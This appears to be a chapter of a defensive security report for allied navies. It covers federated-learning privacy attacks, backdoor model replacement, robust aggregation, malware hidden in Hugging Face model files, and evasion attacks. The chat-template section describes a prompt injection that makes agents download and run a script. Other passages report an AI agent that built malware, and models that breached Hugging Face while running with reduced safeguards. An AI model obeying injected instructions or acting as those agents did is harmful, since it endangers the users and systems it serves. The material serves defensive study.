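Let c be the rate at which the loss rises with z. The gradient for the weights is then c · x, and the gradient for the bias is c. Anyone who sees both can divide the first by the second to get the input x. If the weight gradients are 0.6 and 1.0 and the bias gradient is 0.2, the input was (0.6/0.2, 1.0/0.2) = (3, 5). If the inputs are pixels, an attacker can recover the image this way.

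When a batch contains several images, the division normally gives a mixture of them. Suppose a second image, (1, 1), affects the same neuron with c = 0.3. The gradients add up to (0.9, 1.3) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias, and dividing gives (1.8, 2.6), which is neither image. But many neurons switch off when z is negative, and an image that leaves a neuron off adds nothing to its gradient. If another neuron responded only to the first image, the attacker can recover (3, 5) from that neuron, compute what the image contributed to the mixed neuron, and subtract it. This leaves (0.3, 0.3) for the weights and 0.3 for the bias, and dividing gives (1, 1).

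Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, repeated this subtraction until no neuron had exactly one unknown image left. Their attacker is the coordinator, which has the model and can therefore check each recovered image by computing the gradient it should have produced. Without tampering with the model, they recovered 94.7% of the images in ImageNet batches of 128, but only 17.5% in batches of 256. For handwritten digits, they recovered only 1.7% in batches of 128. A coordinator that altered the model's parameters recovered 98% of the images in ImageNet batches of 300.

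These are exact copies, not typical examples of a class. However, the tests used a small two-layer network with random weights and one gradient per batch. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave to future work both updates from several local steps and the convolutional layers that many image models begin with. They also found that the attack recovers unusual images first, because these activate neurons that few others do. That is worrying for a navy, whose first pictures of a new submarine could well be among them.

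### Gradient inversion by optimisation

When no such division is possible, an attacker can guess an image and correct the guess. Given the observed gradient g, the attacker looks for the image x that makes

distance( ∇ℓ(x), g ) + λ · R(x)

as small as possible, where ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient the guess would produce and R(x) penalises unnatural pictures, for example speckled ones. The search resembles ordinary model inversion, except that it aims for the particular images behind one update.

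Early demonstrations of gradient inversion produced recognisable photographs, but Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, found that the attack mostly fails on modern image models. They tested it under conditions that strongly favoured the attacker, with one image per update, one local step and a known label. Of five standard classifiers trained on ImageNet, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that to noise. Three object detectors leaked nothing useful during normal training.

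Small design choices had a large effect on whether a network leaked training images. Two versions of ResNet-18, an older network, differ only in whether they normalise their internal values before or after certain layers, and only one leaked in normal training. Valadi and colleagues suspect that making normalisation depend on an image protects it, because the gradient then becomes a more complicated function of the image.

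Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of both batch size and image resolution. The attack also works less well on a trained model, or when participants take several local steps. It works much better when the coordinator tampers with the model, but participants can detect many such changes by inspecting the model they receive.

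Fine-tuning may be riskier. Allies who adapt a large public model could exchange only small sets of added parameters. Guo and colleagues successfully attacked such updates at low resolution but not at high. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) reports a stronger attack on vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. On batches of four images, the attack raised a structural similarity score, where 1 means identical, from 0.126 to 0.628. The improvement was smaller on batches of 16 or 32.

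| Model | Images per update | What the attacker recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, random weights | 128 | 94.7% of ImageNet images, exactly | Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi |
| The same | 256 | 17.5% | Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi |
| Swin-T classifier | 1 | Coarse but recognisable structure | Valadi and colleagues |
| The same | 2 | Almost only noise | Valadi and colleagues |
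| Three object detectors | 1 | Noise or faint colour | Valadi and colleagues |
| Vision transformer with added parameters | 4 | Images with a similarity score of 0.628 | *Breaking the Privacy Promise* |

A navy that trains a modern detector with large batches and many local steps therefore faces a fairly low risk of leaking whole photographs this way. The evidence is limited, because each test in Valadi and colleagues' paper used a single target image and excluded attackers who have an image generator trained on similar pictures. A curious ally with its own ship photographs could build such a generator. Five of the paper's seven researchers also work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated-learning software. An update too blurred to yield a photograph may still support membership or property inference.

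Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, they did not extend the project after Sweden's data protection authority concluded that one participant might be able to reconstruct private information from the other's model weights.

### Replacing the shared model

A participant can also send a false update. In the ship classifier that responds to a painted mark, the parameter v determines the effect of the mark, and an attacker wants to lower it from 0 to −200. The two honest navies have no pictures of marked ships, so their updates to v are zero. If the attacker's navy trains a backdoored model and honestly reports −200, the average is only about −67, and a marked ship of 250 m still counts as the long type. If it reports −600, the average is

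(−600 + 0 + 0) / 3 = −200

and the coordinator installs the backdoor in everyone's model.

To replace the whole model with a chosen one, X, the attacker multiplies its update by n/nₖ, which is 3 for three equal participants:

update sent = (n / nₖ) · (X − w_t)

The new model is exactly X only if the other two updates are zero. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) explains that this is nearly true once training has almost converged, because honest participants then return roughly the model they received. Earlier in training, the new model is X plus a third of the sum of the other two updates.

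*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) tested this on a model that predicts the next word. Full replacement required a factor of 100 in this set-up, and with that factor the backdoor worked every time after a single round. Smaller factors also worked well and were less conspicuous. Vassilev and colleagues note that most such backdoors fade if the compromised participants stop taking part regularly. They last longer if the attacker hides them in parameters the model hardly uses for anything else.

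An attacker can also exploit the weights in the average. The coordinator has no images to count, and if it relies on the number each navy reports, a navy that claims 1,000,000 images instead of 100,000 gets 83% of the weight.

### Norm limits, medians and Krum

Researchers call a participant that may send anything "Byzantine", after a classic problem about disloyal generals. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no weighted average of the updates can tolerate even one Byzantine participant, so the coordinator needs a different rule for combining updates.

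The simplest change is to limit the length, or norm, of each update by clipping it, as DP-SGD does with gradients. With a limit of 30, the attacker can no longer send −600 and can lower v by at most 10 per round. But v still reaches −200 after 20 rounds, because nothing in the honest navies' data pushes it back. A norm limit slows a patient attacker, which is useful mainly if someone is looking for the attack in the meantime. A tighter limit also slows learning from honest updates.

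Another rule takes the median of the updates for each parameter. The median of −600, 0 and 0 is 0, so the backdoor fails. But the median can also discard rare knowledge. If only one navy has photographed a new submarine, the updates to a parameter that helps to recognise it might be 0.9, 0 and 0, and the median is again 0. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, equals the median when there are three participants.

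The median can also point the wrong way. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest gradients, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2, and the median of all five is −0.1, so the model steps in the wrong direction. One attacker is enough among three navies. If the honest gradients are −0.1 and 0.3 and the attacker sends −4, the median is again −0.1.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, treats each update as a whole. It assumes that honest updates lie close together and selects the one with the nearest neighbours. With n participants, of which at most f are Byzantine, the score of update i is

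sᵢ = Σ |gᵢ − gⱼ|², summed over the n − f − 2 updates gⱼ closest to gᵢ

and the update with the lowest score becomes the update to the shared model. Suppose five navies send 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 6, and at most one is Byzantine. Each score then covers the two nearest neighbours:

| Update | Two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.4, then 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.10 |
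| 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.8 and 0.5 | 57.29 |

Krum selects 0.4. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) states that Krum's guarantee requires n ≥ 2f + 3, where n is the number of participants and f the number of attackers. Tolerating one attacker therefore takes at least five participants, so three allies cannot use Krum. With n = 3 and f = 1, the rule compares each update with n − f − 2 = 0 neighbours, so every score is zero and the choice is arbitrary.

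*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) modifies Krum to compare each update with one more neighbour, and proves a guarantee whenever fewer than half the participants are Byzantine, which covers one in three. The squared distance between the chosen update and the honest average is then at most 12 times the honest updates' mean squared distance from that average. The guarantee is therefore of little use when the honest navies' updates differ widely. If they send 0.3 and 0.5, the chosen update lies within about 0.35 of 0.4. If they send 0.2 and 2.0, it may lie anywhere within about 3.1 of 1.1, a range that includes steps in the wrong direction.

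A popular extension, MultiKrum, averages several low-scoring updates instead of picking one. Practitioners had preferred it for years because it performed better, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that it is robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

Small groups are normal outside defence too. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) examines seven real healthcare datasets, each with two to six institutions, whereas experiments on robust rules usually simulate 20 to 100 participants. Many published success rates therefore come from groups much larger than most alliances could assemble.

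### When honest allies look like attackers

All these rules assume that honest updates resemble each other, but allies cooperate largely because their data differ. If four navies patrol temperate seas and a fifth photographs ships among ice, the fifth navy's update will differ from the rest, and Krum will never select it. The joint model then stays poor at recognising ships in ice, even though the other navies may have invited the fifth to fix that weakness.

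The same differences help an attacker, because a false update stands out less when honest updates vary more. *ProDiGy* (2025) describes malicious updates as increasingly hard to distinguish from honest ones as the participants' data diverge. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that two well-known rules that limit outliers without removing them can fail when the data differ greatly and many participants are malicious. Both papers propose improved rules. Vassilev and colleagues are sceptical of the whole approach, because a determined attacker who knows the rule can design an update that satisfies it.

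Excluding a participant can also lower the model's performance even when the suspicion is correct, because the participant's honest data is lost. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* examines how much of the drop in performance after a large hospital turns malicious comes from the attack and how much from losing that hospital's honest data. A navy that supplies two thirds of the images is hard to replace. If the robust rule weights updates by the amount of data, it also stops protecting the others once that navy is compromised, because its protection then depends on the attacker's share of the data rather than the number of attackers.

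Three allies have a better option if they can agree on a coordinator they all trust. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) give the coordinator a small trusted dataset for testing the updates. Their method needs only two honest parties, the coordinator and one participant, and nobody has to know how many attackers there are. They tested it against flipped labels, reversed updates and random noise, which all tend to raise the loss on ordinary images, but a backdoor may not raise it. The navies would also have to pool some images for the dataset, including some that show ice.

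### Hiding individual updates

The defences above require a coordinator that can read every update, but this access also makes gradient inversion easiest. Several cryptographic methods prevent the coordinator from reading individual updates.

In secure aggregation, each pair of navies agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose the updates are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. Navies A and B share the number 7, A and C share −2, and B and C share 4. They send:

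- A: 0.3 + 7 − 2 = 5.3
- B: 0.5 − 7 + 4 = −2.5
- C: 0.4 + 2 − 4 = −1.6

The masks cancel, so the total is 1.2, the same as without them, but the coordinator can learn little about any one update from its masked value. Real systems use much larger random numbers and a form of arithmetic that makes each masked value look completely random. The extra computation is modest. The main complication is that if a navy loses its connection, some masks no longer cancel, so the protocol needs a way to recover them.

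Secure aggregation is a special case of secure multi-party computation, which can compute more than sums. Each navy splits its secret into random-looking shares, for example 12 into 40, −75 and 47, and gives one share to each party. The parties can add shared numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages for every multiplication or comparison. The method hides the inputs and all intermediate results from the parties unless too many of them collude. Training a large neural network requires an enormous number of multiplications and comparisons, so communication between the parties can become the bottleneck.

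With homomorphic encryption, the navies send encrypted updates, and the coordinator adds them up without being able to read them. Whoever has the key can decrypt the total, but could also decrypt any individual update they obtained. The navies should therefore split the key so that no one can use it alone. Addition takes fairly little computation, but more complicated calculations are far slower than on ordinary data, and the encrypted files are much larger.

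Trusted execution environments rely on hardware instead. The coordinator's program runs in a protected area of a processor. The processor encrypts that area's memory and issues a signed statement, called an attestation, about which program is running. The navies check the attestation before they send anything. This is much faster than computing on encrypted data and works with almost any program, but the navies have to trust the chip's manufacturer and design.

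| Method | Hides | From | Still visible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Each update | Coordinator and other participants | The sum | Extra messages; handling of lost connections |
| Secure multi-party computation | Inputs and intermediate results | The computing parties, unless too many collude | The agreed result | Network traffic |
| Homomorphic encryption | Data during computation | Whoever computes without the key | The result, to the holders of the key | Slow computation; large files |
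| Trusted hardware | Data in memory | The machine's owner and operator | The program's output | Trust in the chip and its physical security |

Trusted hardware turned out to be less physically secure than many users had assumed. In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on protected environments in Intel and AMD server processors. In each, someone with physical access to the machine places a cheap device on the connection between processor and memory. Depending on the attack, they can read protected data, change it, or obtain the keys that sign attestations. A host with such a key can claim to run the agreed program in a protected environment while running something else outside it.

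The manufacturers do not promise protection against people who can open the machine. That is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears hackers on the internet, but it does little for a navy whose updates go to a server in another navy's building, where a curious ally could open it. The allies could put the server on neutral ground under joint guard, or combine the hardware with secure aggregation so that breaking the chip reveals only the sum of the updates.

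### What a sum reveals among three

Secure aggregation hides each participant's update in a total, which gives little protection when there are only three navies. If the total is 1.2 and Navy A's own update was 0.3, A knows the other two add up to 0.9. If B tells A its update, A can also work out C's. If C misses a round, A can work out B's update without any help. In a federation of two, like the Swedish one, each side can always calculate the other's update exactly.

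The protocol doesn't cause this, because in ordinary federated averaging every navy also receives the new model and can subtract its own contribution. Secure aggregation only keeps the coordinator from learning more than that.

A sum of two updates is still harder to invert than one. If each navy sends a single gradient from 64 images, the remaining sum is equivalent to a gradient from 128. On Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's small network, an attacker could still recover nearly all ImageNet images from that sum, but the attack would mostly fail if each navy used 128 images. Navy A would not automatically know which partner took a recovered photograph, but it could work that out if it recognized a quay in the background. Adding noise for differential privacy would limit what the sum reveals but make the model somewhat less accurate.

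### Hidden updates cannot be inspected

Secure aggregation also hides an attacker's update from the coordinator. If one navy sends −600 for v, the coordinator sees only a masked number and a total of −600. It may suspect something is wrong, but it cannot tell who sent the false update, and it cannot apply a norm limit, a median or Krum to updates it cannot read. If the attacker spreads the change over many rounds, the total may not look odd either.

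Some protocols try to keep each participant's update private while also resisting malicious participants. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) builds this resistance into secure aggregation and draws on Krum, whose condition again rules out groups of three. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The coordinator proves that it excluded the updates that pointed in an unusual direction and averaged the rest correctly. Partners and outside auditors can check the proof without seeing any navy's update. This stops a dishonest coordinator from quietly dropping an ally's contribution, but it doesn't help the exclusion rule tell an attacker from a navy with unusual data.

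The navies could also run the inspection inside trusted hardware or through multi-party computation, so that a program checks the updates without any person seeing them. They have to agree beforehand on what the program should reject. If it rejects an honest navy's update, that navy's engineers will want to know why, and the answer may reveal something about the other navies.

For three allies I would expect testing of the joint model to matter more than the choice of averaging rule.

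Each navy can test every new version of the model on its own private photographs before installing it. This does not reveal anyone's update, and it catches crude sabotage, but it will miss a backdoor if the photographs do not contain the trigger.

Published results from defence would help allies choose between these methods. Bogdanov lists several military-funded projects. In one, VORMSI, Cybernetica and the US Air Force Research Laboratory worked on exchanging warnings of cyberattacks. The US Office of Naval Research Global funds another, PAI-MACHINE, to develop cryptographic protocols for allied AI. Bogdanov gives no accuracy figures, running times or costs for any of the projects.

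## Malware in model files and machine-learning software

The three navies have to open each other's files whichever rule they use to combine their updates. In every round, the coordinator opens three updates, and each navy then opens the new joint model. If opening a file can run code, an intruder at one navy could take over the coordinator's server before the server compares the updates using Krum or the median.

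Files from public platforms carry the same risk. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, had about 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026, and anyone with an account can add one. Malware in a repository attacks the computer that opens the infected file. The repository may contain a working model or no model at all.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

To save a model, a program has to turn the objects in its memory into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialisation. Most machine-learning software is written in Python, whose standard tool for this is pickle. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that pickle writes a small program for rebuilding the objects, and that loading the file runs this program.

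For one layer of a ship classifier, the program might do the following:

1. Make a list of the numbers 0.7, −1.2 and 0.4.
2. Call the function that turns a list into an array.
3. Store the array under the name "layer 1".

Step 2 is dangerous because the file itself names the function to call, so an attacker can name one that starts another program. That program starts when the victim loads the file, even if they never give the model any input.

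PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, puts a pickle file inside its model format. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious PyTorch models on Hugging Face. Both opened a "reverse shell", a connection that lets someone elsewhere control the computer. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either model. ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours.

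These two models were probably a test of the method. They did not imitate a popular model, and PyTorch's normal loading function could not open them because they were compressed in an unusual way. The software company JFrog had found other malicious models earlier. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% of these were PyTorch models and about 20% opened a reverse shell, but many came from a South Korean research network and may have been tests by security researchers.

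*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a file, reported on 30 March 2026, that looks more like a real attack. The file was named after a well-known Chinese language model and was downloaded 108 times in three days. The pickle file was only 10.2 KB, while even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes, so checking the file size would have exposed it.

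Some libraries load pickle files on the user's behalf. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes a flaw in one of them, NVIDIA's Merlin Transformers4Rec. The library loaded saved training states unsafely, which could give an attacker full control of the machine.

### Code that comes with a model

Some models need code that the standard libraries lack, so their authors include Python files in the repository. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run these files only if the user allows it by setting an option called trust_remote_code. Loading the model then runs the author's code with all of the user's rights.

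A campaign on 24 November 2026 relied on this option. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. A new account published a fake Llama model whose configuration file directed the loader to malicious Python files, which ran before the loader read any weights. The repository also contained two malicious pickle files and a chat template designed to run code.

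JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the malware. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent ran the malware on its own machine, which published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later the account published another model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no data from real victims and could not identify the person directing the agent.

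Some attackers persuade the user to run a script. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, in a Hugging Face repository. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the repository's description matched OpenAI's almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed silently.

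The fake Privacy Filter became the top trending repository on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. The number of infected computers is unknown, since even a genuine download causes no harm until someone runs the script. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly the same script, all uploaded on 24 April.

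Attackers can also spread malware through Hugging Face without offering a model. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages for hosting demonstrations) that led visitors to malware disguised as tools for the game Roblox. Most of the activity was on 29 and 30 November 2026. Visitors had to copy and run a command, or download and open an archive.

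### Settings that can name a function

Model files also contain metadata, such as the type and size of each layer. In January 2026 Unit 42 reported flaws in three libraries that passed this metadata to Hydra, a tool from Meta that builds whatever object is named in the metadata. The developers expected only the names of their libraries' own components, but Hydra accepted the name of any Python function. A user who loaded a model with altered metadata would therefore have run the attacker's code.

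| Library | Purpose | Reach on Hugging Face | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | Building many kinds of AI model | Over 700 models | Version 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS (Salesforce) | Forecasting from time series | Hundreds of thousands of model downloads | 31 July 2025 |
| FlexTok (Apple and the Swiss university EPFL) | Encoding images | Tens of thousands of model downloads | June 2025 |

Palo Alto Networks notified the developers in April 2025, so fixes were available months before publication. By December 2025 it had found no malicious model that exploited the flaws. The "tens of millions" of downloads it reported are downloads of popular models that use these libraries, not a count of vulnerable computers. Still, the NeMo flaw had apparently existed since 2020, and an organisation that hasn't updated its copy remains exposed.

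Uni2TS and FlexTok load their weights only from safetensors, a format designed so that it cannot run code, but the code that read their settings was unsafe. In October 2025 Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face. Almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way, though many may use it safely. In April 2026 *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* (Cherny, 2026) reported another NeMo flaw that let a malicious model run code without any warning.

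### Chat templates and programs hidden after the weights

GGUF is a file format for running language models on one's own computer. Besides the weights, a GGUF file usually contains a chat template, a short script that arranges the user's message in the form the model expects. The script can also add text that the user never sees. Pillar Security (2025) warned in July that attackers could use the template to give a model hidden instructions. They could also have a hosting platform display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one. Pillar Security informed Hugging Face and the developer of LM Studio, a program for running such models. In their replies, both left it to users to check what they download.

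For *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson searched for malicious templates in metadata from about 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. He narrowed the metadata to around 50 different templates worth reading, none of which was malicious.

In November, a researcher at malspark, a security site, scanned all public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) describes the method each account used. One account had attached a Windows program to the end of two model files. Software that runs GGUF models stops reading after the weights, so the models worked normally and the hidden program did nothing.

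On 26 November the account replaced the two templates. The models then began every reply with a command to extract and start the hidden program, which could steal passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. Talking to the model did not infect the computer unless the user ran the command (*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, 2026).

The other account aimed its three models at AI agents that can run commands. When a message contained a certain common phrase, the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with the necessary permission could do so without its user noticing. This is a prompt injection like the one in the ally's shipping report, except that the instruction comes with the model rather than in a document. Nobody recovered the script, so its purpose is unknown.

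The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* gives 2,807 by 29 November, by which time Hugging Face had removed all five. It's unclear how many downloaders ran anything, though the original report's headline called them victims. Anyone who downloaded one of the first account's models before 26 November received the hidden program without the command that starts it.

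Malware can also be hidden in a model's weights. Changing a weight from 0.73128461 to 0.73128977 makes practically no difference to the model's answers, so the last digits of many weights can encode other data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that antivirus software may not check the weights. But another program has to extract, reassemble and run the malware, so the attacker also needs another way to run code on the computer. Rounding the weights to fewer digits will usually destroy the hidden data.

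### Compromised software packages

A tampered software package can infect a developer's computer even if the developer never opens a suspicious model. Some package managers run a setup script during installation, and that script can contain the malicious code. Otherwise, the code runs when a program first imports the package.

The Hacker News (2026) describes a JavaScript package whose setup script silently installed ValleyRAT, a program for controlling other people's computers. HiddenLayer found that a server used by the fake Privacy Filter had also distributed malware that contacted the same control server as this package. ValleyRAT is usually attributed to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group. HiddenLayer calls the two campaigns only "possibly linked", and a shared server is weak evidence that Silver Fox was behind the fake model.

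In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to Python's public index under the same name as a component of the daily test version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Installation software downloaded the public package instead of the real one. The malicious package collected files, including keys for logging in to other computers, but ran only when a program imported it.

In December 2024 attackers broke into the release process of Ultralytics, whose YOLO software many developers use to detect objects in images. They published versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency. The malicious code was in the packages that users installed but not in the public source code, so reading the source would not have revealed it.

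| Where the malware is | What must happen before it runs |
|---|---|
| Pickle file | Someone loads it without restricting which functions it may call |
| Code beside a model | The user permits the model's code, or runs a script from the repository |
| Metadata | A library with a flaw loads the model |
| Chat template | The model applies the template, and then a person or an agent runs the command it suggests |
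| End of a file, or the weights | Another program extracts the malware and starts it |
| Software package | Someone installs the package, or a program imports it |

A chat template can also run code directly if a server processes it outside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the template can do. The fake Llama model's template contained code meant to run this way.

### What stolen credentials allow

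A computer that trains models usually holds keys to other systems, because the training software has to fetch data and save results. The malware that ARTEX built searched for these keys. According to ThreatRoundup, the malware copied the settings in which servers often keep passwords, along with access tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers. A later version also looked for stored models and database settings.

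Suppose malware on one navy's training server steals the server's keys. With keys to the image store, the intruder can copy the classified photographs without model inversion. Keys to the model store give the intruder white-box access to every model there. Keys that permit changes are worse, because the intruder can add false labels or replace a finished model with a backdoored one. With access to the build system, which turns source code into finished software, the intruder can put malware into the next release, which the navy would then sign and send to its allies.

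Stolen keys still work after the malware is deleted. HiddenLayer advises victims to wipe the computer and replace every password, token and key stored on it. They should also end all browser sessions, because a stolen session cookie can let an intruder in without the second login step.

Hugging Face suffered an intrusion in July 2026. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a server in the company's data-processing system. The intruder stole cloud credentials and moved through several groups of internal servers. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) adds that OpenAI later attributed the attack to its own models, which it had been evaluating with deliberately reduced safeguards.

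Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) relays the company's statement that it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. This is reassuring but does not rule out unnoticed tampering. For an alliance with a common platform, how the attacker got in matters as much as what the attack did. Partners who exchange only labelled images may still face risks like those of model files, because software that unpacks and converts a dataset can have the same kinds of flaw.

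### Safe formats and safe loading

The most effective defence against malicious pickle files is to stop using them. A safetensors file holds only the model's weights and some text, and the format itself runs no code when the file is loaded. The text can still name a function, however, and vulnerable versions of FlexTok would have called it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends formats like safetensors wherever possible and says they rarely have significant disadvantages. Three navies that regularly exchange models could agree to accept only these formats.

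Safetensors does not allow anyone to attach a program to the end of a model file, but the other files in the repository still need checking. 黃 cites analysts' warning that models in this format also depend on a chat template, which comes in a separate file. The software that reads a format can also have flaws. In *Bleeding Llama*, msuiche describes a 2026 flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running GGUF models, that could leak the contents of a server's memory. Around 300,000 servers on the internet were potentially vulnerable before the developers fixed the flaw.

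A navy that has to open older files can restrict what they may do. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has loaded only weights by default, which would have blocked the pickle files in the ARTEX campaign. Users can turn this restriction off to make an old model work. Even with it on, a malicious file could exploit a memory flaw that Cherny reported in PyTorch.

The trust_remote_code option has failed in several ways. Zaban and Shani examined diffusers, a Hugging Face library for generating images, with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked a repository for custom code in one step and loaded the model in another, so code that the check missed but the loader found ran without the user's permission.

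In one variant, an attacker has about 0.3 seconds to change the repository between the check and the main download. A repository with 10,000 new downloads a day has one every 8.6 seconds on average, so the attacker would need about 29 attempts to catch one user. Hugging Face fixed the diffusers flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026. In June, *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw in Transformers, the company's library for language models, that also let code run without permission.

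Users can protect against later changes by requesting a specific version of a repository instead of the latest. This would also have helped with the GGUF models, whose templates changed days after the upload. If a navy had approved one of them on 25 November and its ally had downloaded the latest version on the 27th, the ally would have received a template that the navy had never examined.

### What scanners miss

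Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware. Its pickle scanner used a block list of functions known to be dangerous. According to ReversingLabs, researchers at the security company Checkmarx found functions that could run code but were not on the list. The January 2025 models exposed another weakness. Their pickle files were damaged after the malicious part. The scanner first checked whether the whole file was valid, so it stopped with an error. Python carries out the instructions one by one and would have run the malware before reaching the damage. Hugging Face then changed the scanner to handle such files.

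An allow list is safer because it rejects everything except a few approved functions. NVIDIA fixed NeMo with an allow list. The library now also checks which function a name actually refers to, because the same function can be available under several names.

Later cases show that scanners still miss malware:

- When halaali198 found the fake Qwen2 model, every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported no problem or not yet examined it.
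- Antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the GGUF models with hidden programs, as ThreatRoundup reports.
- The ARTEX account's model without weights drew no warning. It contained no pickle files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to find.

These cases cannot be used to calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows how many malicious files the scanners caught or how many remain undiscovered. Several of the companies that report misses, including ReversingLabs and Palo Alto Networks, also sell scanners.

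A stricter scanner also raises more false alarms. The malspark scan found five malicious models among 3,273,389 repositories, or about one in 650,000. A scanner that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean repositories would raise about 3,300 false alarms. A navy that imports a few dozen models a year can use a much stricter scanner than a public platform can, and can have a person check every alarm.

### Loading in isolation

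A navy that wants an unfamiliar model can assume the file is malicious and open it where it can do little harm:

1. Download one exact version to a disposable virtual machine that holds no credentials or other data.
2. Disconnect the machine from the network.
3. Load the model and save only its weights in a safe format.
4. Copy out that one file and delete the machine.
5. Run the weights with the navy's own software and a chat template that someone has read.

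This protects the navy even if no scanner recognises the malware, because only a list of numbers leaves the machine. Watching the virtual machine for suspicious behaviour is less reliable. Both the program behind the fake Privacy Filter and the one hidden in the GGUF files checked whether they were running in a test environment, so a test that finds nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a file is safe. Isolation can still fail if the virtual machine has a flaw that lets malware escape, or if the converted file exploits a flaw in the software that later reads it.

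A model in daily use often needs a network connection, so its owner has to limit what the connection allows. The ARTEX malware sent stolen data to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A firewall that allowed all traffic to the platform would have let the data through. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that run models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. AI agents need similar limits, because an agent that cannot run commands cannot carry out a template's instruction to run a script.

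Converting a model to a safe format does not remove a learned backdoor, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights. If the weight that makes a ship classifier respond to a painted mark is −200 in the pickle file, it is also −200 in the safetensors file.

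## Misleading or copying a model in use

A navy that has safely opened an unfamiliar model still has to use it on pictures of enemy ships. The enemy controls how those ships look, so it can try to mislead the model by altering them, which is called evasion. An attacker can also copy the model by querying it, often to prepare for an evasion attack.

### Searching for a small change

An evasion attack keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers were already fooling simple spam filters this way in 2004, and in 2013 two teams independently used gradients to find such changes efficiently. Goodfellow and colleagues later reduced the search to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

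x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ ℓ( f(x; θ), y ) )

Here x is the original picture and y is its correct label. The gradient ∇ₓ gives how steeply the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each value is positive or negative, so every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same small amount ε.

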